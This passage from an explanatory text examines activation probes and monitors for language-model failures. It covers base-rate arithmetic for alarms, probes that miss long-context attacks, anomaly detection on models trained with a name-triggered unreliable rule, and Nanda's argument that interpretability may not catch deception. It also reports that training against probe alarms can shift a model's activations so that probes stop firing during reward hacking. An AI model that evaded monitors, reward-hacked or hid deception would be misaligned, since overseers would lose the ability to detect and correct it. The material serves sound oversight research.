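A probe can detect corrupted solutions almost perfectly yet predict at close to chance whether the model will recover, because detection compares corrupted solutions with clean ones, while prediction compares corrupted solutions with each other. For example, if every clean solution scores below 0.05 and every corrupted one scores between 0.97 and 0.99, the probe detects corruption perfectly, but the small differences among the corrupted scores may have nothing to do with whether the model recovers.

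The near-chance result is also narrow in scope. Goel and colleagues counted a corrupted solution as a failure only if the model got the final answer wrong but had got it right in the clean version. The four variants without reasoning solved 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning on solved 12.8%, so most corrupted solutions couldn't count as failures, whatever effect the planted error had. The researchers had also trained the probes to recognise corruption, and a probe trained directly on the outcomes might have predicted them better.

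Goel and colleagues preregistered a prediction that an alarm lasting several steps would indicate failure better than a single high score. Neither measure separated the spoiled answers from the others.

Other failures may be hard to predict because the model lacks the knowledge needed to recognise them. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was high. On three sets of prompts, they predicted whether the model would decline to answer for over 15%, 44% and 83% of prompts, and about 90% or more of those predictions were correct. They also predicted some failures to follow a required format, but not wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports more success with a similar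 method, this limit may depend on the model and the questions.

### Three responses to an alarm

Goel and colleagues tried three responses when a probe's score passed the threshold:

- **Reprompt:** add an instruction to recheck the work.
- **Replace:** delete the previous step and have the model write it again.
- **Branch:** have the model write several versions of the next step, and keep the one with the lowest probe score.

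These are the combined results for 65 corrupted solutions with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Response | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Branch | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Replacing the step had the largest net gain, but it corrected 21 answers and spoiled 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Branching did less harm. With Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers and spoiled none, but it needs roughly ten times as much computation.

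The best response also seemed to depend on the kind of error, though each kind had only 9 to 16 examples. Replacing the step corrected seven wrong-unit answers and spoiled one, but for percentage errors it corrected two and spoiled four. A system could choose its response by the kind of error if it could tell which had occurred, but the researchers had no detector for that.

The replacement experiment also gives some evidence about whether the models use what the probe detects. The probe flagged 96% to 100% of corrupted solutions before the replacement and only 32% to 39% afterwards, but accuracy did not rise to match. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the probe can decode the error, and suggest that what it detects may not be the immediate cause of the wrong answers. This evidence is weak because the models also failed most of the clean problems, so removing the error often left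 them with a problem they couldn't solve anyway. Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one would be a more direct test.

### A calibrated probe with uneven misses

An alarm is easier to act on if it shows what kind of failure has occurred. Subhnil and colleagues tested this with a probe that estimated how likely a solution's final answer was to be right. The probe was well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error of 0.014 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.024 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

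To classify the wrong solutions, the researchers cut each one off at many points and had the model continue from each point, usually 8 or 16 times. A *capability gap* is a problem the model almost never solved, even starting from the question. In other cases, the model could still succeed until one *fatal step*, such as a sign error halfway through a sound method. In a *near miss*, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. The table shows how often the probe missed each kind by giving a wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being right.

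| Wrong solutions | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Fatal step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

Good overall calibration can hide this difference, as it hid the rare category's low accuracy in the earlier 1,000-answer example. An operator could catch more errors by raising the 50% cutoff, but would also get more false alarms.

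Near misses are the failures that another attempt is most likely to fix. A capability gap requires a better model or a person, but the probe usually gives the operator no warning of one.

Differences in length, difficulty and similar factors explained part of the gap between fatal steps and near misses. After the researchers accounted for these factors, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the larger model, and from 22 to 3.7 for the smaller. They had decided in advance to disregard any gap below 8 points, so only the larger model's result counts as an effect.

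Another probe, trained on how often continuations succeeded, reversed the pattern. With the larger model, the original probe scored a fatal-step solution higher than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the new one. Both probes read the same layers, so how a probe ranks failures depends on how researchers train it, although the two differed in too many ways to identify what caused the reversal.

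Probes were also poor at finding the fatal step, which an operator needs to know to send the model back to an earlier point. A probe trained to find it came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution. The labels came from a small number of continuations, so they may have been too noisy for any probe to do much better.

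### When failures are rare

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound answers. If 1% of 10,000 answers are failures, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 failures and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 sound answers. Only about 14% of its 575 alarms are real.

In general, for a failure rate *π*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

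| Failure rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The monitor separates failures from sound answers equally well in all three rows. At a 1% failure rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% for half of its alarms to be real.

Whether it is enough for 14% of alarms to be real depends on how the operator responds to them. If a check costs £5 and an error costs £40, checking 575 flagged answers costs £2,875 and prevents £3,200 of losses, so it is just worthwhile. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the checks would cost about £2,540 and prevent only £320 of losses. In Theron's experiment, more than 56% of alarms had to be real for the response to improve the Llama model's results, so a monitor with 14% real alarms would have made them worse.

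A monitor that uses little compute can instead select which answers get a more compute-intensive check, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends. The paper's probes detected conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user, with an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data unlike their training data. Medium-sized language models did about as well but used much more compute.

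Suppose a slower check confirms 90% of the 80 true alarms and 5% of the 495 false ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 25 false ones, so 74% of the remaining alarms are real. But the 20 failures that the first monitor missed never reach the second check. The calculation also assumes that the same answers don't mislead both checks.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor's detection rate can fall sharply when the inputs change, just as the image models' confidence stopped tracking their accuracy in the dark. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in probes developed to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are misuse by people rather than faults in the model, but the probes work in the same way as those for errors.

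The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. In the long attacks, the harmful request was a small part of a similar prompt.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
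| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt fails because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 2 per token, harmless code scores −1 per token, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. The request alone would raise the alarm. If harmless code fills the rest of a 10,000-token prompt, the average is (100 × 2 − 9,900 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.97, and the probe raises no alarm.

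Using the highest score solves this problem but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million set off the alarm by chance, a 1,000-token prompt would set it off 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging scores over ten tokens at a time reduces the effect of a single stray score. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

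The probe that averaged ten tokens at a time still missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 20.7%. A combined system, in which the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini, had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting their thresholds.

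Changes to the model can also make a probe fail. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalizing a model for probe alarms during training could shift its activations so that the probe's scores fell, even in runs where cheating never became common.

### Looking for anything unusual

Developers have to choose what a probe should detect and collect examples of it, so they may overlook a kind of failure. *Anomaly detection* needs no examples of failure, because the detector learns what activations look like during normal operation and flags large departures. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, propose using it to find suspicious training signals that people can investigate or discard.

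The *Mahalanobis distance* is a common measure of how unusual a set of activations is. It is their distance from the normal average, adjusted for how much each activation usually varies and which ones vary together. For example, if two unrelated activations both average zero but have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a value of 5 is very unusual for the first but ordinary for the second.

The research group EleutherAI tested such detectors on Mistral 7B. It trained copies of the model to answer accurately when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from Alice's group. The test used hard questions and new names from both groups, so even normal test cases differed from the detectors' training data.

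The best detector that could judge each question as it arrived used the Mahalanobis distance and had an average AUROC of 0.87. Another reached 0.94 by analysing the test questions as a batch, which an operator could do only after collecting many of them. Both were almost perfect on most of the ten sets of questions but did poorly on a few. In one of these few, a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so even the normal hard cases probably looked unusual.

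Detectors that succeeded on one model did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B in tasks other than arithmetic, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*. Llama had learned both ways of answering, but its activations for the two were closer together than the first model's. EleutherAI called the results discouraging. Even a detector that worked on every model would still need to distinguish faults from harmless oddities, such as typing errors that briefly disturb a model's activations.

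### Nanda's argument about deception

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, using methods such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Its supporters often argue that a deceptive model could fake its answers and its behavior in tests, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who led the study of the network that learned to add, once accepted this argument. In 2025, however, he argued that current approaches to interpretability will not detect deception with high reliability.

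One reason internal monitors fail is that researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't check directly whether an explanation of its activations is right. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reproduces activations only approximately, and what it leaves out could be important. Models may also rely on a huge number of messy, half-learned rules that no simple explanation covers.

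Nanda's other main reason is that a search can't prove that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would be evidence, but finding nothing might only mean that the search missed it. Behavioural tests have the same weakness. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be confident that no such mechanism exists.

Internal evidence should be more trustworthy than outputs as long as companies train outputs heavily to seem friendly and helpful but rarely train activations to look innocent. That advantage may disappear once developers use a probe's alarms in training. Current explanations cover far less than 99.9% of a model, so researchers cannot yet rely on running only the part they understand and discarding the rest. Even if they understood that much, rules that each make sense could combine in unexpected ways.

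Nanda's standard is very demanding. He was considering systems much smarter than people, and suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He also acknowledged that AI systems doing the research might find much better methods. He did not recommend abandoning interpretability, and thought several imperfect checks were better than one. On this view, a probe that is no more accurate than the other checks can still be useful if it makes different mistakes.

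### Measuring whether two monitors fail together

Two monitors are more useful together when they make different mistakes. For example, if each detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of sound answers, then in 10,000 answers with 100 failures, each monitor alone would catch 80 failures and raise 495 false alarms.

| Arrangement | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80 | 495 |
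| Two with identical errors | 80 | 495 |
| Two with unrelated errors, act if either raises an alarm | 96 | 965 |
| Two with unrelated errors, act only if both do | 64 | 25 |

A second monitor with unrelated errors can reduce either the missed failures or the false alarms, but not both with these simple rules.

An operator can find out how closely two real monitors resemble these extremes by running both on the same known failures and counting those that both miss. If each misses 20 of 100 and their errors are unrelated, both should miss about four (20% × 20%), so the second catches about 16 of the 20 that the first missed. If they miss 15 of the same failures, the second catches only five. The operator should make the same comparison for false alarms.

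The correlation between the monitors' scores is a poor substitute for these counts. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that it barely predicted the benefit of combining monitors. Monitors may agree because they detect the same real problems or because they make the same mistakes. The operator should also compare the number of extra failures caught with the number that random flags would catch. Carmichael's medical test did not include this comparison.

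The counts should be separate for each kind of failure, since two monitors might catch the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones. The two probes with opposite rankings in the study by Subhnil and colleagues might complement each other, but the researchers scored them on different sets of solutions, so nobody knows how many failures both would miss.

Measuring how often two monitors miss the same failures requires many failures, which take a lot of work to collect. At a failure rate of 1%, an operator would have to check about 10,000 random answers to find 100 failures. Planting errors takes less work, but two monitors may be less likely to miss the same errors when those errors are planted than when they occur naturally. For hidden deception, researchers can count shared misses only in models that they have trained to deceive or already know to be deceptive. Two monitors might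 make unrelated errors on those models and still both miss deception that arose in some other way.
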